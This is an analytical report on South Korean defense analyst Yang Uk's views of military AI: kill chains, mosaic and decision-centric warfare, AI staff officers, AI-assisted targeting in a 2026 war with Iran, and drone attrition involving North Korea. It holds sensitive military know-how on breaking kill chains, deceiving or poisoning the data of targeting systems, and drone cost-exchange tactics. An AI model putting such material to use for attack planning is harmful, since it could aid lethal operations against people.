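# Yang Uk on military AI, drones and South Korean defense

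## Who Yang Uk is and how he sees US-Chinese military competition

Yang Uk (양욱) is a South Korean defense analyst and a research fellow at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank in Seoul. He writes on military strategy and weapons, and much of his recent work concerns artificial intelligence and drones. He argues that armies now win by deciding faster than their enemies and by replacing cheap weapons as quickly as they lose them. He thinks South Korea keeps buying advanced equipment without having decided how to fight with it.

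Before becoming a researcher, Yang founded and ran IntelEdge, one of the first private military companies in South Korea, according to the Asan Institute. He holds a law degree from Seoul National University and a doctorate in military strategy from Korea National Defense University. He later studied North Korea's strategy and its weapons of mass destruction at the Korea Defense and Security Forum, and he lectures at the Korea Military Academy and Hannam University.

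He has also advised the government. CSDS's *Yang Uk*, a profile from a research center in Brussels, lists advisory committees of all four armed services, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the defense ministry and the Office of National Security. These are largely the bodies whose policies he assesses, which gives him a closer view than most outsiders have but is also a reason to check his judgments of them against other evidence. Even so, Yang (2026), in *한국의 드론 안보* ("South Korea's Drone Security"), criticizes the defense ministry's drone policy at length.

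That issue brief is one of his two main research publications on these subjects. It has an English summary, Yang (2026), in *South Korea's Drone Security*. The other is a report of about 60 pages, Yang (2022), in *모자이크전을 통한 결심중심전의 미래전* (roughly, "Future War as Decision-Centric Warfare through Mosaic Warfare"). Both Korean texts have notes that readers can follow up. Most of his other writing on military AI is short columns for newspapers and the magazine *Economy Chosun*. The columns give no references, and some appeared within days of the events they interpret, so they are better evidence of what Yang thinks than of what happened.

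### The OODA loop and the kill chain

Yang's account of modern war starts from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot. Boyd described combat as a repeated cycle, the OODA loop, in which each side observes, orients itself (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts. A pilot who completes the cycle faster changes the situation before the opponent has finished judging it, so the opponent acts on outdated information. Boyd developed the idea from air combat and extended it to whole campaigns. Yang emphasizes orientation. In his view, an enemy who is confused about what is happening decides late or not at all.

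The kill chain applies this loop to the business of hitting a target. South Korea's own defense plan uses the term, and Yang insists that it does not properly mean a preemptive strike. It means dynamic targeting, the pursuit of something that was on nobody's list beforehand. Planners can study a bridge for years. A truck that carries a ballistic missile may be in the open for only a few minutes. The US Air Force divides the work into six steps, which for such a launcher run as follows:

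1. Find: a satellite watching a wide area picks up unusual movement.
2. Fix: operators turn more sensors on the spot, establish the vehicle's exact position and confirm that it is an enemy launcher.
3. Track: commanders assign a drone or surveillance aircraft to keep it in view as it drives.
4. Target: they choose a weapon and a unit that can reach it in time, check the danger to friendly troops, and approve the attack.
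5. Engage: the unit takes over the track, moves into range and fires.
6. Assess: analysts check whether the launcher is destroyed and whether the weapon worked. If the launcher survived, the process goes back to step four or five.

The 1991 Gulf War showed why speed mattered. American air orders required targets 48 to 72 hours in advance, which was too slow to hit Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, so the Air Force flew patrols in the hope of catching them. By Yang's figures, the targeting cycle had fallen to six hours in the 1999 Kosovo air campaign and to about 30 minutes by 2002.

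Yang gives two dates for the second figure, 30 minutes. For the 2002 date, he cites a March 2003 article in *Air Force Magazine*. In a newspaper column, *휴민트 중요성 더 커진 'AI 기반 전쟁'* (on human intelligence in "AI-based war"), Yang (2026) gives the same figure for the operation that captured Saddam Hussein, which took place nine months after that article came out. The 2002 date is therefore better documented. The 30 minutes covers only the final stage, after a long search for the target. The column notes that this search remained the slowest part, since collecting and analyzing the intelligence could take years. Yang thinks AI has now shortened it.

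### Breaking the chain

Yang thinks American military dominance after the Cold War rested on this ability to find and strike almost anything, more than on any particular aircraft or missile. In his account, the United States gave up conscription after Vietnam and could no longer count on numbers, so it turned to sensors and precision weapons to offset the size of the Soviet forces. The Gulf War seemed to show that this approach worked. Then the United States spent about twenty years fighting terrorists and insurgents while China and Russia rebuilt their armies and studied how the Americans fought.

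According to Yang, they found that each link in the chain depended on a few expensive machines. In the launcher example, nobody notices the launcher without the satellite, and without the surveillance aircraft it drives off and disappears. If jamming cuts the communications, the order to fire never arrives. One broken link is enough to stop the attack, and the earlier the break, the less of the chain still works. Yang's evidence is mostly about weapons that could break these links. China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile in 2007 and tested the same missile again in 2010 and 2014. Russia has long-range air defenses that threaten reconnaissance aircraft, and both countries have invested in electronic warfare.

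Yang's engineering logic is sound, but his figure for Chinese defense spending is not. He writes that China spends about 5 percent of its economic output on defense each year, while outside estimates are usually below 2 percent. His argument still holds because it depends on what Chinese weapons can reach, not on how much China spends.

The older American answer would have been a still better machine. Yang thinks that road is closing. The F-22 fighter took 19 years from the start of development to service, and China's industry is now too strong for the United States to open up the kind of technical gap it once enjoyed. In AI, he adds, some assessments even favor China. So the United States turned to AI and to larger numbers of cheaper, partly autonomous systems. The aim is a kill web, a network in which many sensors, decision-makers and weapons can replace one another, so that losing a satellite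 or an aircraft no longer stops the attack. (Mosaic warfare is the American concept for fighting this way.)

### From networks to decisions

Network-centric warfare, which US officers developed in the 1990s, already aimed to link everything together. It connects sensors, decision-makers and "shooters" so that they share one picture of the battlefield and can coordinate without waiting for detailed orders. Its supporters cited Metcalfe's law, the claim that a network's value grows much faster than its cost. The law is based on the number of possible links between units, which is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* units, so ten units have 45 possible links and a hundred have 4,950.

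Yang objects that more links also bring more information, and somebody still has to decide what to do with it. He compares sensors and shooters to eyes and hands, which are no use without a brain. As American networks grew, decisions still went up a central chain of command, and sorting the useful reports from the rest could make decisions slower than before. Who should decide also depends on the target. A headquarters can direct strikes on fixed sites across a large campaign, but when a launcher appears for only a few minutes, the special forces team that can see it may be better placed to call in the attack.

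This led to the move to decision-centric warfare, which aims to decide faster and better than the enemy while disrupting the enemy's decisions. Network-centric warfare tried to clear away the fog of war, but a commander in decision-centric warfare creates it for the enemy by splitting forces into small units and recombining them unpredictably.

Much of this comes from Bryan Clark, an American defense analyst whose reports Yang cites throughout. In *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare*, Clark expects such concepts to work best in conflicts short of a fight for national survival. He argues that leaders are more likely to turn to attrition when their government's existence is at stake, and that the toughness and firepower of individual units may then matter as much as good decisions. A full-scale war between the two Koreas would be a fight for national survival. Yang pays little attention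 to this difficulty in his 2022 report, but he gives attrition a much larger place in his 2026 work.

### China's "intelligentized warfare"

Yang sees Chinese doctrine moving in the same direction. China spent years building what it called an "informatized" military, one organized around digital networks. In October 2017 Xi Jinping made "intelligentization", the use of AI throughout the armed forces, a main line of development. Yang says intelligentized warfare adds a cognitive domain to the physical and informational ones. In his description, people fight alongside and against machines, the line between war and peace blurs, and victory is measured primarily by political gain rather than physical destruction. He considers the most important element to be the attack on the enemy's judgment, in which China would try to control what its opponents know and so break their will to compete, if possible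 before any fighting starts.

Other specialists support the outline of Yang's account. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, finds that a 2020 textbook from China's National Defense University presents intelligentized warfare as the dominant model of future conflict and counts cognitive operations among its essentials. Koichiro Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, makes as strong a claim as Yang. In *New Tech, New Concepts*, he describes intelligentized warfare as an innovative concept centered on human cognition, which Beijing intends to use to gain control of Taiwan without a conventional war. He also notes that few studies of the subject focus on cognition, so Yang's emphasis on it is defensible but unusual.

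Others give more weight to technology and organization. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, describes a debate inside the Chinese military in which officers expect AI to share in command decisions and the scale of the change depends on how far the technology develops. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, see integration as the key to China's goals. China's problem is then rather close to the one Yang sees in South Korea, which has the equipment but lacks the connections between its parts.

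Doctrine shows what an army wants to be able to do, and there is some evidence that China is working toward its goals. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes a rapid push to bring AI into the Chinese military. The center has also examined thousands of purchasing requests that the military published in 2023 and 2024. Aita (2025), in *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power*, records that the Beijing parade of September 2025 included a stealth drone and an unmanned underwater vehicle. But a purchasing request only shows what the military wants to buy, and a parade doesn't test whether the equipment works together under attack. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, raises the possibility that the Chinese military expects too much of AI. In his 2022 report, Yang sets out China's ambitions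 but doesn't really examine how many of them are achievable.

A search of his publications from 2025 and 2026 found few statements on US-Chinese competition in military AI. His column on the parade, *독재자들의 회합, 80주년 '전승절' 열병식* ("A Gathering of Dictators"; Yang, 2025), opens with the meeting of Xi, Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un and with the Communist Party's claim to the victory over Japan. The 2026 drone brief discusses China mainly as a supplier of electronic parts and manufacturing capacity. The 2022 report remains the fullest source for his view of the rivalry.

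### Replicator and the American turn to cheap drones

Yang's main example on the American side is Replicator, a Pentagon program to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous drones. His newspaper column *우크라이나 전장의 드론과 북한, 그리고 피의 교훈* (on Ukraine's drones and the "lesson of blood"; Yang 2024) presents the program as a response to the war in Ukraine and to China's advantage in numbers. He predicts that the Trump administration will probably continue it. He dates the plan to May 2024, but the Pentagon had announced it in August 2023.

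Yang reports that in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States used several hundred LUCAS drones, a low-cost one-way attack model copied from Iran's Shahed-136. The United States had relied on the far more expensive Reaper and Global Hawk, but was now buying weapons cheap enough to lose. This fits his prediction of a turn to cheap drones, but it does not show whether Replicator survived or met its target.

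Such drones might not help much against China. In *America's Drone Delusion* (RUSI, 2025), the air power specialist Justin Bronk argues that the lessons of Ukraine do not apply to a conflict with China. Geography also gives some reason for caution. By Yang's own account, the zone that small drones dominate in Ukraine reaches some 10 to 20 kilometers beyond the front line. The Taiwan Strait is many times wider. Korea looks much more like Ukraine, with two armies facing each other across a land border, so Yang's case for cheap drones is stronger there than in the Pacific.

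### What the alliance would need

An American general would lead the combined US and South Korean forces in a war, and the two governments have long planned to hand that role to a Korean general. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, notes that on the surface the transfer changes who leads the combined command. Yang thinks this surface view has misled South Korean politics. He concludes that a Korean general who had the title but no access to the American network could not, in practice, direct American forces.

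The network he means is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the US effort to link the sensors and weapons of all its services. In 2022 Yang judged that South Korea had not fully achieved even network-centric warfare. Each service ran its own tactical network, and the main military communications system could not carry the data the newer methods require. He wanted one network for all the services, designed from the start to connect with JADC2.

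Yang distinguishes interoperability, which lets the two forces work together, from interchangeability, which lets a unit from one army replace a unit from the other and requires shared doctrine and fully compatible interfaces. Suppose a Korean radar is following the missile launcher from the earlier example. With interoperability, it can pass the position to an American battery, whose own headquarters then arranges the strike. With interchangeability, the Korean commander's system already lists the American battery among the available weapons, and if a Korean battery is lost, the American one takes its place. Yang holds that a combined command under a Korean general needs interchangeability.

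In 2021, Clark said JADC2 contained separate army, navy and air force projects and had concentrated on communications, while commanders still lacked tools for quickly devising and comparing plans. South Korea could connect to such a system and still make decisions slowly, which by Yang's own reasoning would defeat the purpose. American standards were also changing, and a smaller ally that builds to them has to keep rebuilding its systems to match.

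Yang's later columns shift the emphasis from the network to the people using it. In *전작권 전환, 그 이후는 준비돼 있는가* (Yang, 2026), on whether South Korea is ready for what follows the transfer of wartime operational control, he writes that how South Korean and American forces integrate matters more than who commands them. He had just taken part in an international war game in the United States, where Korean-led operations repeatedly used American forces late or inefficiently. He therefore calls for replacing scripted exercises with ones that train commanders to decide amid confusion. His observation is relevant, but it comes from a single game, and he does not name its organizers or give its rules.

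A month later he found a model in the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. In *이란 공습이 보여준 동맹의 미래* ("The Future of the Alliance as Shown by the Strikes on Iran"), Yang (2026) attributes the strikes to a single system that combined Israeli intelligence, AI-assisted targeting, cheap drones and precision weapons. He wants South Korea and the United States to integrate in the same way, and has since called for drone cooperation that includes Japan (Yang 2026, *한·미·일 드론 협력은 선택 아닌 필수*). The comparison is limited because the United States and Israel chose when to attack, while South Korea would probably be responding to an attack. Yang also doesn't describe any Israeli general commanding American units, so the strikes are better evidence for sharing intelligence and targets than for the interchangeable forces he says a Korean commander would need.

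## What AI should and should not decide in war

Yang thinks AI should do the work of a military staff while a person keeps command. Yang's 2022 report bases this position on three ideas. Decision-centric warfare is the aim of making better decisions than the enemy. Mosaic warfare is one way to pursue that aim, using many small units that commanders can recombine. The kill web is the network that connects those units in a fight. An army can also pursue the aim in other ways, and Yang mentions Chinese and Russian plans to feed an opponent false data.

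DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began to publicize mosaic warfare in 2017. The name refers to a mosaic because a mosaic can lose a few tiles and still show its picture. A kill chain is more like a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece fits only one place and a missing piece spoils the picture. In mosaic warfare, the commander also keeps rearranging the tiles to surprise the enemy.

Extra tiles can make a kill chain more likely to survive enemy attack. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the chain's six steps has an 80 percent chance of surviving. The whole chain then survives only about 26 percent of the time (0.8⁶). If every step instead has three interchangeable systems, each with the same 80 percent chance, at least one of the three survives 99.2 percent of the time, and all six steps survive about 95 percent of the time. This assumes that the systems fail independently.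 If they all depend on one satellite link, an enemy can stop them all by jamming it.

No country can afford very many F-35s, so Yang wants a mix of expensive and cheap equipment. Crewed aircraft would carry the sensors and direct the mission, and autonomous weapons would make up most of the force.

### How the AI staff would work

A kill web offers more combinations of units than a human staff can compare in a few minutes. Yang's solution is "human command and machine control", a formula he takes from Clark and his co-authors. Applied to the missile launcher from the kill chain example, it would work roughly like this:

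1. The commander decides what to do, in this case to destroy the launcher before it fires, and enters the mission and the estimated size of the enemy force.
2. The AI staff collects data from every unit it can reach, including how close each one is and whether it can do the job.
3. It simulates different combinations of those units.
4. It offers the commander a few options, perhaps a nearby rocket battery, a fighter already in the air, or a ship's missile with army drones to confirm the hit.
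5. The commander picks one or rejects them all.

Yang compares this to KakaoTaxi, a Korean app that finds a passenger the nearest suitable cab. The request no longer has to go up one service's chain of command and down another's. Small units would also gain staff support, which only battalions and larger formations have today. Yang thinks this matters most when a junior officer loses contact with headquarters. Without a staff, he argues, such officers often judge badly or fall back on textbook tactics that the enemy can predict.

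His report is inconsistent about whether the machine or a commander makes the final choice of forces. In his description of the American model, the machine selects the forces and passes the mission to them. In his chapter on Korea, it recommends forces to a commander, who decides. South Korea's defense ministry has since announced a project with a similar name, which aims to develop an "AI Staff Officer" model by 2028 (Choi 2026, *South Korean Military-AI Integration*).

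### The Korean version

Yang's "K-mosaic warfare" is a response to a shortage of soldiers. His report projects that the pool of men available for conscription will fall from about 280,000 in 2022 to about 130,000 in 2038. He wants drones and ground robots to replace the missing soldiers. He also wants the unit that can respond best to act, whichever service it belongs to, so a warship might strike a target on land or an army battery might strike one at sea.

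He also changes the OODA loop. The American design has separate groups of systems for observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Yang merges the first two because the drone that detects a vehicle is usually also the one that identifies it. This leaves three functions, written O2-D-A, which match a slogan the South Korean military already uses, "see first, decide first, strike first". He recommends sorting the country's weapons programs under the same three headings.

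This makes sense for buying equipment, but it narrows Boyd's idea of orientation, which meant understanding the whole situation. In the Korean version, orientation covers little more than telling friend from foe and getting the target's details. A drone can establish that a truck is a missile launcher. It is harder to tell whether the truck is a decoy or its movement a bluff, and the three-part scheme does not make this anyone's specific job.

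### GIS Arta

Yang's best evidence that this works is GIS Arta, a Ukrainian program that assigns targets to artillery. Drones, rangefinders, smartphones and radars supplied by NATO feed it the positions of Russian forces. Its "fire calculator" then works out which nearby weapon best suits the target. Yang writes that this cut the time between identifying a target and firing from 20 minutes to 30–45 seconds. In a footnote, he adds that the London *Times* put the new time at one to two minutes.

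New America's *How Ukraine's "Uber for Artillery" is Leading the Software War Against Russia* (2023) also gives 30 to 45 seconds, but as the best case, and the figure covers only the time until the "fire mission", the order to shoot, not the shell's flight. According to RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*, a shell fired to 25 kilometers takes 75 seconds to land, and a Russian targeting cycle of three minutes is close to the physical limit. If that flight time is added to both of Yang's figures, the total falls from a little over 21 minutes to about two, which is still roughly ten times faster and enough to catch vehicles that would otherwise have moved on.

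Yang's main case is the Russian attempt to cross the Siverskyi Donets river in May 2022, where he says Ukrainian artillery and aircraft destroyed more than 70 armored vehicles. Software helped the Ukrainians concentrate their fire, but part of the success came from the slower work of figuring out beforehand where the Russians would build their pontoon bridges.

Little of what GIS Arta reportedly does requires advanced AI. According to New America, a user picks a target on a touchscreen, the program highlights the batteries in range, and an algorithm matches the target's type, position and range to the available guns. The program grew out of a ballistic calculator that a Ukrainian artillery officer wrote in his spare time. Most of the gain probably comes from connecting people who previously had to pass messages up and down a chain of command. Yang also credits much of the gain to the network,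 especially the Starlink satellite service. In an April 2022 column, he wrote that AI and drones are useless without a good network.

GIS Arta is good evidence for the kill web but weaker evidence for the AI staff. It finds a gun for a target that a person has already chosen, whereas Yang's AI staff would compare whole plans of action.

### Why a person should command

Yang gives three reasons for keeping command human. The first is that command takes creativity. He sees it as the art of putting the enemy in a dilemma, which he thinks AI can do only to a limited extent. He was judging the software of 2022, and this reason gets weaker as software improves.

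His second reason is that relying on an "AI commander" could violate human rights and international norms, and that only people should weigh such questions. This argument is more durable than his first because it does not depend on how good the software is, but he gives it a single sentence and does not say which norms he means.

The third is that the AI staff may be wrong about new tactics. A simulation may rate an unfamiliar plan as unlikely to succeed when it would work in a real battle because the enemy did not expect it. Yang therefore lets the commander overrule the machine. But commanders also overrule good advice, and Yang offers no way to tell an inspired plan from a bad one before the battle. Mosaic warfare also depends on surprise, and if the AI staff favors plans that resemble past successes, an enemy with similar software may be able to guess them.

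An, Min and Eom (2023), three Daejeon University researchers who also propose a Korean form of mosaic warfare, set the same limit on AI. They would build the AI staff so that it could not change, refuse or ignore a commander's decision. But they say a commander who distrusts a recommendation and asks how the system reached it will be too late to act. The commander would therefore keep full formal authority but have little choice but to trust the machine when time is short.

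### Who approves each strike?

In his report, Yang says that people must make the command decisions in combat, but he never says that a person must approve each strike by an autonomous weapon. In the American kill chain, a commander approves the attack. In his account of mosaic warfare, crewed systems direct the autonomous weapons, which carry out the missions they receive. That description could fit a person who approves every shot or one who approves a single mission in which the weapons choose several targets.

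The gap is widest when communications fail. Yang expects the enemy to cut the network, and he wants dispersed units to keep fighting with their own local groups of autonomous weapons. An officer in the unit who can still reach the weapons could approve each attack. The report does not say what a weapon should do once it loses contact with everyone. It also describes the government's plan to move toward full autonomy but does not discuss what human approval would remain.

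If a person had to approve every strike, jamming could prevent much of the force from striking, which is the weakness that autonomous weapons are supposed to remove. Yang's model needs to address this problem, which "human command" alone does not solve.

### AI and human intelligence in the Iran war

The American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026 gave Yang a much larger example than GIS Arta. In his *Munhwa Ilbo* column of March 5, he writes that AI can do in hours what once took dozens of analysts several months. He adds that an attack on a gathering of leaders can fail if it comes a minute late, and he credits AI with the rapid killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

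There is good evidence that AI helped. The Israelis had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier, according to *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), a *Financial Times* report republished by The Irish Times. Algorithms added bodyguards' addresses, working hours and routes to files on the people they protected. In the CNN report *Hacked traffic cameras and US intelligence*, Shalev and Diamond cite an Israeli source who described a "target production machine" that took in intercepted messages, satellite images and agents' reports and produced a location as a 14-digit grid coordinate. A team of people checked its recommendations.

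But several other things had to go right. Officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer for *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026) that Israeli intelligence had followed the almost weekly meetings of Khamenei and his closest advisers for much of the previous year. Officials had considered striking the group before the June 2025 war but put the idea aside because the nuclear program came first. On the day of the strike, the CIA had a human source with more concrete information than the cameras and phones could give, according to The Irish Times. Israeli doctrine also requires two senior officers to confirm a target's location independently. And Khamenei was above ground, although he had bunkers that Israeli bombs could not have reached.

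AI probably made the search faster and more complete, but the reporting does not show that the strike would have failed without it. Most of what is publicly known about the system comes from anonymous Israeli officials, who have reasons to make it sound formidable. A strike in Qom a few days later suggests some limits. Israel bombed the headquarters of the assembly that was to choose Khamenei's successor, expecting dozens of members to be there, but they had met online. An Israeli official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the aim was only to stop the meeting.

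Yang writes that the Khamenei strike was possible because of human sources and an intelligence network built up over many years, which is a better explanation than the one he gives about AI. He adds that even an excellent system's output is worthless if its input is inaccurate, and he therefore worries about cuts to South Korea's military intelligence and counterintelligence commands. The Khamenei case supports his concern, though South Korea would need sources inside North Korea, which is much more closed than Iran.

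Bad data can also come from the enemy. In a May 2026 column for *Economy Chosun*, Yang argues that an enemy can paralyze a force without firing a missile by deceiving its sensors, poisoning its data or distorting its algorithms. He says GPS jamming and false data were both widespread in the Iran war. The kill web does not automatically protect against this, because it can spread a false report as quickly as a true one. Human sources help only if they are independent of the poisoned data.

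The war also tested the larger claim behind decision-centric warfare, that breaking an enemy's ability to decide will break its will to fight. Yang said in April that the attacks wrecked Iran's regular forces but never fully paralyzed its dispersed command, and that Iran would not give way on its nuclear program or the Strait of Hormuz. The government-funded Korea Institute for Defense Analyses in Seoul thinks Iran used the mosaic idea against the United States by dispersing its own command. Iran was the slower side, and it survived partly because of this dispersal.

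### The paradox of speed

Yang is more uneasy about speed in his May column than in his earlier work. He describes a "paradox of speed" in which, as AI takes over more of the decision process, people have less time to step in and the two sides' machines begin to react directly to each other. In his view, human delay used to be a safeguard. An officer who needed twenty minutes to confirm an attack might discover in that time that the radar was wrong. Yang points to repeated warnings during the Iran war that automated detection and response around the Strait of Hormuz could cause local clashes to spread, but he does not name an incident in which this happened.

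Choi, a researcher at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, describes how the same thing could happen in Korea. An imperfect system may misread what North Korea is doing. Faster decisions may lead to fighting before the two sides have time to communicate. Because AI weapons depend on networks, a limited North Korean attack on one hub could look like the start of an attempt to disable the whole command system, and so provoke a stronger response than the North expected.

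Her most serious case involves nuclear weapons. South Korea is adding AI to its kill chain to find North Korean missiles sooner and decide faster whether to strike them. If Pyongyang believes the South could destroy its arsenal with only minutes' warning, it may use its nuclear weapons early rather than risk losing them. This can happen even if a South Korean officer personally approves every attack, because the danger depends on how quickly the North thinks an attack could come.

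Choi argues from mechanisms that she does not test in a war game or against past crises, so her paper cannot show how likely any of this is. She also says that more accurate border monitoring could reduce false alarms and so make a mistaken retaliation less likely.

An army can make faster decisions and keep real human control if the commander gets some of the saved time. If software finds a suitable gun in one minute instead of twenty, the officer can spend five minutes checking the target and still fire much sooner. In the Khamenei strike, months of planning left time for two independent confirmations. Speed and control conflict when an army uses all the saved time to act faster. Yang's theory encourages this, because under it what matters is being quicker than an enemy who is also speeding up.

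Large numbers of targets make this harder. The Korea Institute for Defense Analyses says AI helped the United States disable about 1,000 sites in the first 24 hours of the war. A single team approving them one at a time would have had about 86 seconds for each. The actual time was surely longer, because many teams share such work and planners had probably studied many of the sites long before. Still, Noah Sylvia, an AI specialist quoted in RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), said the faster tempo pushed commanders to produce targets more quickly. The Korean institute adds that the system's tolerance for some errors led to civilian harm. Yang says little about that harm in his columns on the war, although it is one of the main reasons to want a person to check the target.

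Yang's answer to the paradox is "speed management", which he has hardly worked out. He gives it one sentence in the last of the May column's five proposals, asking South Korea to make AI control and speed management part of its deterrence strategy. His first proposal is for AI-based command and control, because the speed of decisions will probably determine who wins. He does not say how the two proposals fit together or which decisions should stay slow.

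Choi goes somewhat further and wants South Korea and the United States to agree on shared AI safeguards for their combined command and to keep whatever crisis communication with Pyongyang they can. In another of his March columns, Yang describes a related idea he calls "signal management". Seoul would adjust the scale and publicity of its exercises and state consistently that it does not intend to escalate, which it could do without North Korea's consent. Both ideas would help most before a crisis. They don't settle how long a commander should wait when a launcher that may carry a nuclear missile has just come into the open and could be gone, or ready to fire, within minutes.

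## Drone warfare and what North Korea has learned from it

Yang thinks North Korea has understood that a wave of cheap drones forces a commander to make hundreds of urgent decisions, while a missile launcher that appears for a few minutes forces one. In his May 2026 brief, he argues that armies now use up drones like ammunition and expect to lose huge numbers of them, so a country's ability to keep making drones matters more than the quality of each one.

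### Drones as ammunition

Yang's main evidence comes from Ukraine. He puts its drone supply at 800,000 in 2023, 2 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, with a target of about 8 million for 2026, or roughly 22,000 a day. The only source he cites for these figures dates from May 2025, so the 2025 total was probably still a forecast. The growth is steep enough that his argument would hold even if the figures were far off.

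About 1.5 million of the 2024 drones were FPV drones. Yang cites Ukraine's estimate that this type caused some 60 percent of Russian losses. Russia's use of Iran's long-range Shahed-136 rose from about 800 a month in 2024 to more than 4,000 a month in 2025.

Drones in these numbers have changed the front line. No man's land in the First World War was the open ground between two trenches, but Yang describes it in Ukraine as a zone reaching 10 to 20 kilometers from the front, where surveillance drones watch continuously and FPV drones attack anything that moves. Trucks bringing up ammunition and vehicles taking back the wounded are in danger even far from the enemy's guns.

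Quality still matters because each side keeps finding ways to stop the other's drones. In *North Korea's Deadly Drone Bonanza Is Coming to a Peninsula Near You*, Corrado, Alexandre and Ponomarenko (2025) describe how jamming led to jam-resistant drones, how Russia then introduced drones that trail a fiber-optic cable and need no radio link, and how Ukraine began to track those by radar and ram them with interceptor drones. A captured North Korean soldier said that his company's jamming guns worked well until the Ukrainians apparently changed frequency. A million drones built for last year's frequency might be nearly useless. High output helps only if the factories can also change the design quickly, a condition that Yang's contrast between production and performance tends to obscure.

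### What the cost table leaves out

Yang also argues from cost. His table, which he credits to a 2025 conference paper by Laviniu Bojor and colleagues, divides the price of each target by the price of the drone used against it. The last column below recalculates the ratio assuming that success takes ten drones instead of one.

| Drone | Price | Target | Price | Yang's ratio | With ten drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
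| FPV drone | $1,000 | Tank (T-72 or T-90) | $5 million | 5,000:1 | 500:1 |
| FPV drone | $1,000 | Armored vehicle (BMP) | $1.5 million | 1,500:1 | 150:1 |
| Shahed-136 | $30,000 | Patriot PAC-3 interceptor | $4 million | 133:1 | 13:1 |
| Lancet | $35,000 | Howitzer (M777) | $3 million | 86:1 | 9:1 |
| Terra A1 interceptor drone | $3,000 | Shahed-136 | $30,000 | 10:1 | 1:1 |

The table's comparison between FPV drones and tanks holds under almost any correction to the figures. The table gives an old T-72 the same price as a new T-90, though the T-72 is worth much less. Even so, Ukraine could spend thousands of FPV drones on one tank before the drones cost more than the tank. The margin is much smaller for the Lancet, a Russian attack drone used near the front.

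The rows also measure different things. An FPV drone that hits a tank destroys it, but a defender who shoots down a Shahed with a PAC-3 missile saves whatever the Shahed was heading for. If that was a radar or a fuel depot, the missile may have been worth its $4 million price.

The last row shows how a defender can reverse the cost ratio. Suppose an attacker sends 100 Shaheds, at a total cost of $3 million. Firing one PAC-3 at each would cost the defender $400 million. Sending two interceptor drones against each would cost $600,000, a fifth of what the attacker spent, if they stopped every Shahed. If they stopped only 90 and the other ten each required a PAC-3, the defense would cost about $40.6 million. That is about a tenth of the cost of using PAC-3s alone, but far more than the attacker spent. At these prices, the defender spends more than the attacker if even one of the 100 Shaheds requires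 a PAC-3.

Prices are uncertain too. Nah Liang Tuang of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, puts a Shahed at $30,000 to $80,000, and the higher price would cut Yang's ratio from 133:1 to 50:1. He also describes Ukraine's network of 14,000 acoustic sensors, which detect low-flying drones. The network cost about $9.8 million, less than three PAC-3s, and he says Ukraine has shot down over 95 percent of the drones in some attacks while using it.

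### Mixed fires in the Iran war

A defender can run out of interceptors well before it runs out of money, and attacks that mix drones and missiles exploit this. The attacker first sends waves of cheap drones to use up the defender's interceptors, then fires ballistic and cruise missiles when fewer interceptors are left. Yang says Iran fought this way in 2026, combining Shahed-type drones with missiles against American and allied air defenses.

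Yang's two totals for the war seem to conflict, because the later one has fewer missiles. In March, Yang (2026) wrote in *Middle East Drone War Looms on Korean Peninsula* that Iran had fired more than 2,000 drones and over 1,000 ballistic missiles at four Gulf states and other targets. In May, he gave totals of at least 3,000 drones and nearly 1,000 ballistic and cruise missiles.

Yang's March and May figures differ because they count different things. The March figure covers launches in about the first two weeks of the war. The May figure adds up only the interceptions that American and allied forces reported each day, apparently until mid-April, and Yang calls it a conservative minimum. Neither figure is a total for the whole war, and subtracting one from the other would not show how many missiles hit.

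The figures show that Iran could keep up large-scale attacks. They are weaker evidence that it exhausted the defenses, because Yang does not say how many interceptors the defenders fired or had left. Stopping 3,000 drones with PAC-3s alone would have cost $12 billion, and cheaper weapons must have stopped many of them.

Yang thinks the drones also did damage beyond the financial cost. Even when the defenders shot down every drone, they had to detect and identify each one and decide what to do about it. He argues that this slows the whole command system, which would make cheap drones a tool of decision-centric warfare. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements of the slowdown from Iran or Ukraine.

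### What North Korean soldiers learned in Kursk

Yang believes North Korea is adopting drone warfare faster than almost anyone. He points first to the troops it sent to fight for Russia, mostly in the Kursk region. South Korean intelligence estimates that it has sent more than 16,000 since October 2024, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026).

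North Korea learned about drone warfare through heavy losses in Kursk. Corrado and colleagues, who used soldiers' testimony, media reports and social media footage, put its casualties there at 4,000. In late 2024 one Ukrainian drone unit wiped out about 50 soldiers who had tried to hide behind trees and on the ground. The North Koreans then split their platoons into smaller squads, posted lookouts and used snow and fog as cover. A drawing in a dead soldier's diary shows a tactic in which one man lures the drone while two others hide and wait to shoot it.

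These lessons are mostly about surviving drones. North Korea does not appear to have sent drone units of its own, and Russian crews did most of the reconnaissance while the North Koreans led assaults. As Yang says, the North Koreans saw modern drone warfare firsthand, though mainly as targets. They would not have learned how to coordinate thousands of their own drones from Kursk alone.

North Korea is also learning about drone warfare by training at home. Corrado and two colleagues report that its electronic warfare units have exercised with manuals that analyze drone tactics from Ukraine. The air force has held exercises combining crewed aircraft with drones, and it has two special units working out how to use them together. Corrado and colleagues still think the North is unlikely to field its next generation of drones overnight.

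### Russian factories and the CRINK network

North Korea would also need to build drones in very large numbers. Yang writes that it has already sent more than 10,000 technicians and workers to help Russia make them, and that the number may grow to 25,000. His notes cite reports on Alabuga, the Russian industrial zone that produces Shahed-type drones, though his English summary says only that the workers are "reportedly" there. In mid-2025, the Japanese broadcaster NHK also said North Korea was preparing to send 25,000 workers, in exchange for training in operating drones.

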